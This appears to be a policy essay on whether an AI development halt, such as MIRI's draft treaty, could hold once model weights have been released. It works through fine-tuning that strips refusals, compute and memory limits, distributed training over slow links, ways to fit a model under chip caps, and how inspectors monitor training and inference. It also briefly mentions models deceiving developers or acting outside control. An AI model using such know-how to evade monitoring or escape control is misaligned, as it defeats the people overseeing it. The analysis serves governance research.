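Nesov discussed evidence for this picture in April 2025, in comments collected under *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*. A new paper had found that reinforcement learning raised success when models had few attempts and lowered it when they had many. The model without this training caught up somewhere between 50 and 400 attempts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that o3 did better in competitive programming with 50 attempts than o1 did with 10,000. Nesov replied that the two probably came from different base models, in which case the better base could explain much of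 the difference.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) provides newer results that fit neither simple account. It sorts tasks by whether a model always solves them, sometimes solves them or never solves them, before and after post-training. For Google's Gemma-4-12B, the three tests turned out differently:

- On a test of using software tools over several turns, the share of tasks that the model never solved fell from 53% to 26%.
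- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, that share rose from 22% to 45%.
- On a third test the share hardly moved, while the share that the model always solved went from 0.5% to 83%.

The first result looks like a new ability, although some of it may come from learning the format that the test requires. The second is a loss, and the third comes almost entirely from drawing out ability the model already had. The other three models in the study also gained reach on the tool-use test and lost it in WebShop. However, all four models are small, with at most 26 billion weights each.

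Drawing out an ability a model already has can matter nearly as much to a halt as adding a new one. An AI agent doing long research has to get many steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each of 100 steps 90% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it finishes about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes more than a third of the time. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable could therefore turn a model that almost never completes a project into one that often does.

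### The tests behind the modest-gains reply

OpenAI produced the best evidence that gains after release are modest. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have built such a model from scratch. To simulate the attack, they used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods.

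In biology, they trained the model to browse the web, answer specialist questions and find errors planted in laboratory procedures. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. On questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it would not answer. The altered version scored above the expert baseline on those questions but fell short of experts at debugging laboratory procedures. The altered version also beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four in-house tests, by one point, and did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

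In cybersecurity the gains were smaller still. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but within the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor o3 broke into any of the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, including distillation from an early version of o3 and a scaffold that chose among possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

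OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

Few outsiders could match the effort that went into this test. But OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before release, so Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change in its general ability. Meta released Llama 3 before the methods for reasoning training were widely known, which left far more for others to add. Nobody can tell from small gains with 2025 methods how much a method invented in 2028 would add to the same weights.

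Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. They used limited training data and simple scaffolds, and an attacker might gain more by resuming pretraining with the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

They also left out self-improvement, although OpenAI tracks it as a category of severe risk alongside biology and cybersecurity. They reasoned that the model was far from High in that category and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. That may have been right for gpt-oss, but it meant the experiment did not measure the ability halt advocates worry about most.

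Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a narrower test on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, but includes no scores for them.

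The Inkling result is good evidence about safeguards but weak evidence about improvement, because removing refusals reveals what a model can already do without testing whether somebody could teach it more. Thinking Machines also sells access to Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, which would have little point if customers could not make models better at their tasks.

### Months or years, one subject or many

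The halt argument depends on how much people could improve one set of weights over several years in the general skills that matter for AI research. The available studies address only part of that question.

| Evidence | Breadth | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Usually one subject or benchmark per technique | Techniques up to 2023, mostly measured singly |
| Epoch AI | Most common benchmarks, with the largest gains in maths and coding | The first reasoning models, over months |
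| Wallace and colleagues | Biology and cybersecurity | One effort using the methods of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | Hacking and weapons-related tasks | One round of fine-tuning to remove refusals |

The closest thing to a yearly rate is an informal estimate by Anthropic, cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that improvements after pretraining are equivalent to tripling pretraining compute each year. If a single old model improved at that rate for three years, the gain would be a factor of 27, and the model in the earlier example would perform like one pretrained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. There is little reason to expect this, because the estimate describes an industry that keeps producing new base models and methods, and there may be a limit to how much old weights can be improved.

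Developers rarely state how long they expect an attacker to keep trying when they test a model for release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that they state this time horizon before testing, along with attributes such as the attacker's money and expertise. For a halt on AI development, the relevant horizon could be a decade.

gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity suggest why narrow tests may miss the largest later gains. Most of its mistakes had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output and abandoned promising approaches too early. Training on more hacking puzzles did not fix these problems, which supports Alexander's view that outsiders cannot easily add general ability to a model. But if someone later found a cheap way to fix them, the same model would probably improve at hacking, AI research and most other long tasks together.

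Skilled labour has been one limit on improving released models, and Davidson and colleagues left it out of their costs. AI systems now do some of it. Import AI (2026) describes PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI agents can improve an open-weight model. In August 2026 Locus, a system from the start-up Intology that uses language models to do research, scored 44.7%, ahead of every other AI agent tested. With far more computing power it also beat the human baseline. Unless a halt on new frontier models also restricted tools like this, they would stay in use, and people holding old weights could have more help improving them than outsiders had in 2023.

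## Could small or scattered groups keep training a released model under a cap?

Improving an old model takes chips as well as skill, and governments can restrict chips. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, is a useful test case because it sets numerical limits on how much computation a training run may use and how many chips anyone may own without declaring them.

### The limits in the draft treaty

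The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce these rules:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run below those bans | Over 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training run | Under 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Owner must declare it and accept monitoring |

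An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would break the chip rule by accident. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if their owners network them to work together.

Before a run that needs approval, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to agree in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits but a looser procedure. A run may go ahead if the international agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days.

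The treaty counts all training of a model that predates it as post-training, so anyone who resumed pretraining an old model would face the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues set this separate limit because of open weights. They expected many of the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 to have public weights by the time a treaty began. They write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", but they think governments can prevent large modifications. Under the treaty, people could keep using the old models and train them further, up to the limit.

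How much training the limit allows depends on the model. Training Llama-3-405B takes about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so a limit of 10²³ FLOP allows about 41 billion tokens. The limit is roughly a quarter of 1% of the computation Meta used to train the model. For gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, it is 2%. Most of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey used less than 1% of the computation of pretraining, so much of it would fit under the limit for a model like gpt-oss.

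Improvements that take little compute would not need approval. Teaching Llama-3-405B to reason from 1,000 samples would take an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one-eightieth of the level at which inspectors become involved. The treaty mainly restricts post-training that takes far more compute, such as reinforcement learning at leading companies' current scale.

Articles II and IV apply the limits to each training run but set no total for a model that goes through many runs. A series of permitted changes could therefore add up to a large one.

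### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers and reach half their maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 can carry out about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so sixteen of them manage

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The other times follow from this one:

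| Training total | What the treaty does there | One cluster of 16 H100s | Ten such clusters, pooled without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval becomes necessary | 7.3 days | 18 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training begins | 73 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training new models begins | 2 years | 73 days |

In their notes on the chip limit, Scher and colleagues give the 7.3-day and two-year figures and call a two-year run somewhat impractical. They don't say how long it would take to reach 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for the ban on post-training, though that figure matters most for released weights. An undeclared cluster that anyone may lawfully own could reach it in about ten weeks. The chip limit is therefore a much weaker barrier to modifying old models than to training new ones.

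Inspectors would also have trouble finding clusters this small. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. The coalition could lower the limit to eight, which would double the times in the table, but inspectors would then have to find even smaller clusters.

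A halt would also give people a reason to accept slow training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI paper, applies a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When all three grow quickly, somebody who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake a long run. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which raises T to 740 days. A two-year run that would be pointless today could make sense during a successful halt, but whistleblowers and inspectors would have two years to discover it.

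### Training over ordinary internet links

Ten clusters in different cities can train one model together only if they can exchange their updates to it. In ordinary training, each chip processes some of the data and computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's weights. The chips combine their gradients after every step, which in a modern data centre takes connections of 400 gigabits per second or more. The treaty sets its dividing line at 25 gigabits per second because few connections outside data centres are that fast.

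DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, greatly reduces the need for fast connections. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, it adapts an older technique for training on data spread across many consumer devices. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
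2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, often a few dozen or more.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and shares the difference.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site takes the updated model and begins another round.

If θ is the shared set of weights, θᵣ is what site r has after its H steps, and there are R sites, the average difference is

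Δ = (1/R) × Σ (θ − θᵣ).

The method then treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient for the whole network. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of after every step.

They can also compress what they send. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and each difference takes two bytes, so the full set is 20 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 27 minutes, but after 150-fold compression it takes about 11 seconds. Each site can keep a record of what the compression left out and add it to its next update, so little is permanently lost. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between one organisation using such methods to spread a run over several of its own clusters and volunteers using them to pool their machines. A regulator has one responsible party to pursue in the first case and perhaps hundreds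 in the second.

Scattered training wastes some computation. Rahman estimates that waiting many steps between exchanges wastes 2–10%, and that 150-fold compression wastes about 1%. Averaging the work of many sites usually wastes much more. Training is like looking for low ground in a landscape where height stands for error. If two sites descend into different valleys, the average of their positions may be on the hill between them. Rahman estimates that this effect leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation useful, with the worst results when many sites train a small model.

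Two runs reported in 2026 show the scale these methods have reached. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a newer version of DiLoCo, called Decoupled DiLoCo, trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. The model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard tests. Covenant-72B is much larger, with 72.7 billion weights, and its training used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In May 2026, Rahman knew of no larger published run of this type. The machines spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the model matched Meta's Llama-2-70B after training on substantially less text.

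Training Covenant-72B took about half the computation at which the treaty would ban training a new model, but nearly five times the limit for post-training an existing one. People have therefore already coordinated scattered computers on a larger scale than the treaty would allow for post-training released weights. However, they did it openly, with no government trying to stop them.

### How far scattered training could scale

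Rahman built a simulator to predict what a well-funded developer could do with clusters no faster than 16 H100-equivalents, connections of 100 megabits per second and up to about two years. The table gives the cheapest way to reach three legal thresholds. Its third column also accounts for the efficiency lost because small clusters have too little memory for the best size of model, which forces the developer to train a smaller one for longer.

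| Threshold | Computation left after losses from scattering | Well-planned single-site run of equal quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, California's SB 53 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $3.8 billion |

Small groups could afford the setup in the first row, but only a large company or a state could afford the one in the last row. Even the last setup would produce a model only about as good as one from a single-site run a fifth of the size.

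The prediction for 10²⁴ FLOP is the most reliable, since Covenant-72B has already come within a factor of about two of that amount. The predictions for larger runs extrapolate from experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 sites. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text for the largest runs, which may need more than anyone has collected from the open web.

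These predictions are for pretraining, which Rahman chose because it is the hardest stage to spread out. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier, and people who start from a released model can skip pretraining. Their main difficulty is memory, because training has to store the weights, their gradients and other running totals. In Rahman's scenarios, sixteen H100s can train a model of about 91 billion weights. Llama-3-405B is more than four times that size, so people training it would have to split it between clusters, which would reduce efficiency further, or change only a small part of it.

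MIRI's proposed fix also relies on memory. Its 2026 post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that the original draft already banned pooling small clusters but gave governments no good way to enforce the ban. The post adds a second limit to the definition of a covered cluster, set at 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

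MIRI also expects whistleblowers to expose such an operation, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. That may be true of an attempt at the frontier. But in Rahman's simulation, two clusters are enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and one is enough to pass the limit on post-training. Only a few people would need to know about an operation that small, so whistleblowers would be much less likely to expose it.

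Rahman considers a register of chips more promising than watching internet traffic or limiting connection speeds. Scattered training wastes computation, so it takes more chips than training in a single data centre, and a register that covers most of the world's chips makes those chips hard to collect. A register also works better against large projects than small ones, because several thousand missing chips are easier to notice than sixteen.

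### Adapters, merged models and pooled reinforcement learning

People can also improve a model together without synchronising their computers every few minutes. One way is to share adapters, small sets of extra weights that plug into a model everybody already has. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, for example, it might train two thin grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The thin grids hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full grid, so training them takes much less memory and the resulting file is small enough to share easily. Adapters this small are better suited to adding a particular skill or style than to improving a model's abilities broadly.

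Groups could also merge models. If several groups fine-tune copies of the same model, someone can average the resulting weights, and the combined model may keep what each group added. DiLoCo does much the same thing at the end of every round, but according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, it combines the sites' work less well because they communicate less. Models trained independently for months diverge much more than those at DiLoCo's sites do in a single round, so their changes are more likely to conflict.

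Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers particularly well because most of the work is running the model. Contributors generate attempts at problems, a program scores them, and a central group uses the results to update the weights. Contributors must download each new version of the model but send back little more than text and scores. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Volunteers around the world supplied much of the computing. The new model was only slightly better at maths and coding than QwQ-32B, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

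The treaty covers these methods unevenly. Training an adapter counts as a training run, but small runs need no approval. Merging finished models takes almost no computation and may not count as training, since Article II defines a run as a process that optimises the weights. The rule about chips that work together might cover a coordinated network, but it probably wouldn't cover strangers who download and combine each other's files.

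This gap matters only if many small contributions add up to a large general improvement. Covenant-72B and Decoupled DiLoCo are weak evidence that they do, because both relied on regular synchronisation. INTELLECT-2 is closer to what halt advocates fear because it improved a released model on scattered machines, but the improvement was small.

### Why the treaty bans research on decentralised training

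Article VIII restricts research into distributed or decentralised methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues explain that dangerous training is much harder to prevent when many small, dispersed clusters can do it.

A second reason concerns the declared data centres, where inspectors need to let chips run existing models while preventing them from training new ones. One proposal is to slow the connections between groups of chips, since running a model needs little communication between groups and ordinary training needs a great deal. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, asked whether this would still work if decentralised training improved. Kryś and colleagues report that the newer methods reduce communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. A method that lets volunteers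 train a model over home internet connections could also let a company train one over the slowed connections in a declared data centre.

The ban comes late, because anyone can already read about DiLoCo and the compression techniques behind Covenant-72B, and Rahman's predictions assume only published methods. It could still keep researchers from fixing the remaining inefficiencies, such as the heavy losses when hundreds of sites average their work. Some are working on related problems. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), for instance, lets sites proceed without exact agreement, which reduces waiting but may make training less stable.

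Enforcing the ban means keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could interview many of the companies' technical staff and reward whistleblowers. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and someone outside the 5,000 may be able to make a modest improvement to a public method. MIRI has since studied nearly thirty ways to check compliance with research restrictions, according to its July 2026 summary.

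### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

A compute cap limits the amount of computation, but better algorithms and data achieve the same results with less of it. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, about five chips could do the work of sixteen after one year, and less than one chip could do it after three.

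Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, put the gain at a factor of about 6 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that this estimate ranges from 2 to 50 depending on the model family, and gives a best guess of about 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, and forecast about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. A commenter on the MIRI piece finds such figures reasonable for the falling cost of a given benchmark score, but too high as a measure of algorithmic progress.

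The size of the yearly gain is very uncertain, partly because researchers often do not know how much compute a model's training used. But capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI attributes this more to better data than to methods that work best at large scale.

The treaty would allow new models of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The last column below shows how long better methods would take to make up that hundredfold difference.

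| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Rahman's assumption under the treaty | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's author | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 years |

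The treaty lets the coalition's technical head lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. The United States and China must both agree to keep the change after that. But lower limits require inspectors to find smaller clusters, so the limits cannot keep falling indefinitely. *Is a pause enforceable new paper out* (2026), a forum post about research on verification, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which no government can police training runs.

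### Do these rates apply to old weights?

The estimates mostly describe how quickly pretraining a model from scratch becomes cheaper. Epoch AI found too little public data to calculate a trend for post-training, and Anthropic gave no reasoning for its informal threefold estimate.

There are reasons to expect slower progress with old weights. A new model design usually requires pretraining again, so people with a finished model cannot easily use the new design. Some advances also bring their full benefit only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the measured progress came from running such designs on ever more computation, a cap would stop that part of it. A halt would also stop the supply of stronger models to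 distil from.

People can often use better data to train an old model further. Companies have spent billions of dollars on data, including the tasks that models practise on in reinforcement learning. If someone published a well-made collection of these tasks, anyone with a suitable model could use it. Article VIII could restrict work on new collections, but it could not recall those already in circulation.

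The pretraining rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast G(t), the capability that outsiders can add to a released model, would grow. They do show the danger if the treaty's research ban fails, because groups could then also train new models that surpass the old ones within the same limits.

### Can this halt live with weights already released?

Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty for a world in which people keep using already released weights, so these halt advocates, at least, do not believe that past releases have made a halt useless.

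The chip limit alone does not justify their confidence, since one lawful cluster can pass the post-training limit in ten weeks. But exceeding that limit does not necessarily produce a dangerous model. OpenAI's well-funded attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous added little with 2025 methods, and an extra 10²³ FLOP would probably not change that unless the methods improved. The treaty therefore depends more on its research ban than on finding every small cluster. If software efficiency grew by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, a cluster of sixteen chips would take almost seven years to become sixteen times as productive. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would take about a year and a half.

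The model a group starts from matters just as much. MIRI calls its limits a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods that exist when the treaty begins. That gamble is about new models. Somebody who adds 10²³ FLOP to a released model also benefits from the compute its developer used, perhaps a hundred times as much.

The draft makes a reasonable case that a halt could tolerate released weights if it began while those models were still well short of being dangerous to run, and if governments could register most chips and slow research. It does not show that governments could do either, or that a halt could tolerate whatever developers release before it begins. Each stronger open model leaves less room for improvement before models become dangerous, and limits on later training cannot restore that room.

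## When would running a released model be enough to break a halt?

Limits on further training don't help when a released model is already dangerous to run. In the earlier formula, its capability on release, C, has reached the danger level, D, before anyone adds to it.

Running a released model could cause a catastrophe directly, for instance if the model helped someone build a biological weapon or acted outside anyone's control. A model that is harmless in itself could still be dangerous to run if it is good at AI research. People could run it day and night to look for better training methods, then use those methods to train a far more capable model within the legal limits.

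### Why MIRI wants a halt to come first

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, examines which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later. It calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause large-scale harm or substantially help to develop a model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. Models that can automate AI research qualify because they "could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone".

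Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. If its weights were public, stopping people from running it could be effectively impossible. If the developer had shared them only with a limited group, the authorities might still contain the weights, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

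A model that can do research would also weaken the treaty's ban on research, because the ban depends on keeping track of people. Someone could break the treaty by using a released model to develop banned methods without employing anyone the inspectors knew about.

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty for a world in which running existing models was not yet enough to break a halt. Their proposed halt is meant to prevent, among other things, any AI that could substantially automate AI development. In their notes on Article VII, which covers checks on chip use, they say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They thought a treaty could avoid the harder task because the AIs of August 2025 "don't obviously seem capable enough" for running them to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence.

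They also warned that this would not last. They expect monitoring to become harder the longer capabilities advance before a treaty begins, and they think it might become impossible.

### What inspectors could check

Article VII lets inspectors work inside declared data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared computations to see whether the results match. If these methods cannot provide enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off.

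Much of this is meant to distinguish training from inference. One of the 2026 papers that MIRI summarises describes software that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the chip's data. This would not help much against dangerous inference, because a chip behaves in much the same way whether the model is planning a holiday or an AI training experiment.

Barnett describes two ways inspectors could deal with inference. They could look for prohibited work, such as AI research or biological weapons development. AI companies already screen some requests related to biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive the screening is. Inspectors could instead check that the chips run only approved models. Another paper in MIRI's summary shows that an auditor who knows enough about a facility's hardware and software can reproduce a model's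 output exactly, without having identical hardware. If a data centre declared one model and ran another, its output would not match the auditor's.

Inspectors can do these things only where they have access, and owners do not have to declare the smallest clusters. To control dangerous inference, the coalition would have to monitor those clusters too, although they are the hardest to find.

The draft is also unclear about whether people may improve the way a model runs. Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" to exclude techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompting. But the notes on Article VIII say the research ban would need to cover better algorithms for inference. A group that built scaffolding to make an old model better at research could argue that its work was legal.

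### Open-weight models as AI researchers

Scher and colleagues' judgement about the models of August 2025 would be hard to repeat in late 2026. AI agents can now do some AI research from start to finish, including post-training other models, as Locus did on PostTrainBench. The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the most useful comparison. Its model card gives scores for K3 and several closed models on PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench-Lite, another set of machine-learning research tasks.

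| Model | Weights | PostTrainBench | MLS-Bench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.4 | 49.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 34.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 28.4 | 35.5 |

K3 beat every closed model in the table except Fable 5. Moonshot ran several of these tests itself and used different agent software for different companies' models, so small differences in scores mean little. But an outside paper, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), also finds that K3 came close to the frontier on popular benchmarks at its release. On a test of office work, K3 was second only to Fable 5.

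One reason to doubt that open models could improve themselves is that they cannot work for long enough, as danielms argued in November 2026. K3's results on long software tasks make that argument less convincing. K3 scored 42 on SWE-Marathon, ahead of every closed model in the comparison, although Moonshot warns that Fable 5's score of 35 may be too low because that model hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks.

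None of these tests measures how much a model would speed up progress towards superintelligence. They set a goal and score the result, whereas a researcher also has to decide what is worth trying. In August 2026, Barnett would still let people run existing systems because they are "not catastrophically dangerous". But the paper also says that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own, so it is hard to say how much longer governments could safely allow unrestricted inference.

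Direct harm may come sooner than automated research. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Such a model could cause serious damage during a halt, but it would break the halt only if its attacks could disable the halt or help a system escape control.

### Would Kimi K3 fit under the chip limit?

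K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up

(2.8 × 10¹²) × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 17.5 of them. That means 18 chips, just above the draft treaty's limit of 16.

Four bits per weight is the right figure for K3 because Moonshot trained it to work with four-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onward and released it in that form, as NVIDIA also reports. Many other models are released at 16 bits per weight and lose some quality when people compress them to four. K3's file is a little larger than 1.4 terabytes, partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes. Loading all of it would take 20 H100s, which would have little memory left for the text the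 model is processing.

The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based on computing speed, not memory. Nvidia's H200 computes about as fast as an H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so twelve H200s could hold K3 while counting as only 12 H100-equivalents.

The 2026 memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which MIRI aimed at scattered training, would catch that cluster. K3 would fit under it only if someone compressed the model to less than

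(1.28 × 10¹²) × 8 ÷ (2.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 bits per weight.

QuantTrio has already compressed Kimi K3 enough to run on a single machine with eight H200s, which is under both limits. K3 is divided into many smaller networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. QuantTrio's version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores the experts at 2.5 bits per weight, and anyone can download it. Compression this heavy usually makes a model less accurate, so this version may be worse at research than the one Moonshot tested.

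| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory | Can it hold K3? | Would the owner have to declare it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | Only if compressed | No |
| 20 H100s | 20 | 1,600 GB | Yes, barely | Yes |
| 12 H200s | About 12 | 1,692 GB | Yes | Only since the 2026 change |
| 8 H200s | About 8 | 1,128 GB | Only if compressed | No |
| 4 Mac Studios | Far below 16 | 2,048 GB | Yes | Unclear |

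The Mac Studios show that people can also use slower memory. MindStudio describes a test in which four of these desktop computers, cabled together, ran K3. They took about four hours to build a web application that a cloud service using other models built in about 15 minutes. The Macs read the instructions at around 238 tokens a second, so reading 100,000 tokens of code and test results would take seven minutes. They wrote about 14.7 tokens a second, or roughly 1.3 million a day.

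It is unclear whether the treaty would cover Macs. MIRI explains the new limit as one on high-bandwidth memory, which Macs don't have, but the amended definition refers to "accelerator memory". Article II counts hardware as AI chips if people can effectively repurpose it for AI, so the coalition could decide to include Macs, but to enforce that decision it would have to find a few desktop computers.

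Smaller models are catching up as well. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a post written during a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year. This is partly because developers now train smaller models on more data. That approach may have a limit, because one study cited in the post found that models below a certain size fail to learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they see.

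A successful halt would slow this trend, but the chip limit gives little protection against people running models like K3, and it will give less the later a halt begins.

### The argument that nobody has a plan

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a forum post from early 2025, is about people who run powerful models without precautions. Its author had visited a centre for AI safety research in August 2024 and asked why researchers mostly studied loss of control inside frontier laboratories. The usual answer was that closed models would stay ahead, so trouble would appear in a laboratory first and the world would have time to stop dangerous open releases.

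The author doubts almost every part of this. A laboratory might keep the problem secret. If it published the evidence, experts might disagree about whether the problem was serious, as they did over early experiments in which models deceived their developers. Other companies might keep releasing open models anyway, and no government had promised to stop them. One powerful open model would be enough to create the risk, however careful everyone else was.

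Governments might also be unable to enforce a ban in time. They would have to agree on it worldwide within the months before open models caught up, and the ban would have to hold despite leaks. If people already had the weights, enforcement could require extreme surveillance and severe penalties for possession. The author points out that decades of enforcement have not eliminated film piracy. The author does not recommend such measures or generally support restricting open-source AI, and asks researchers to look for alternatives while there is time.

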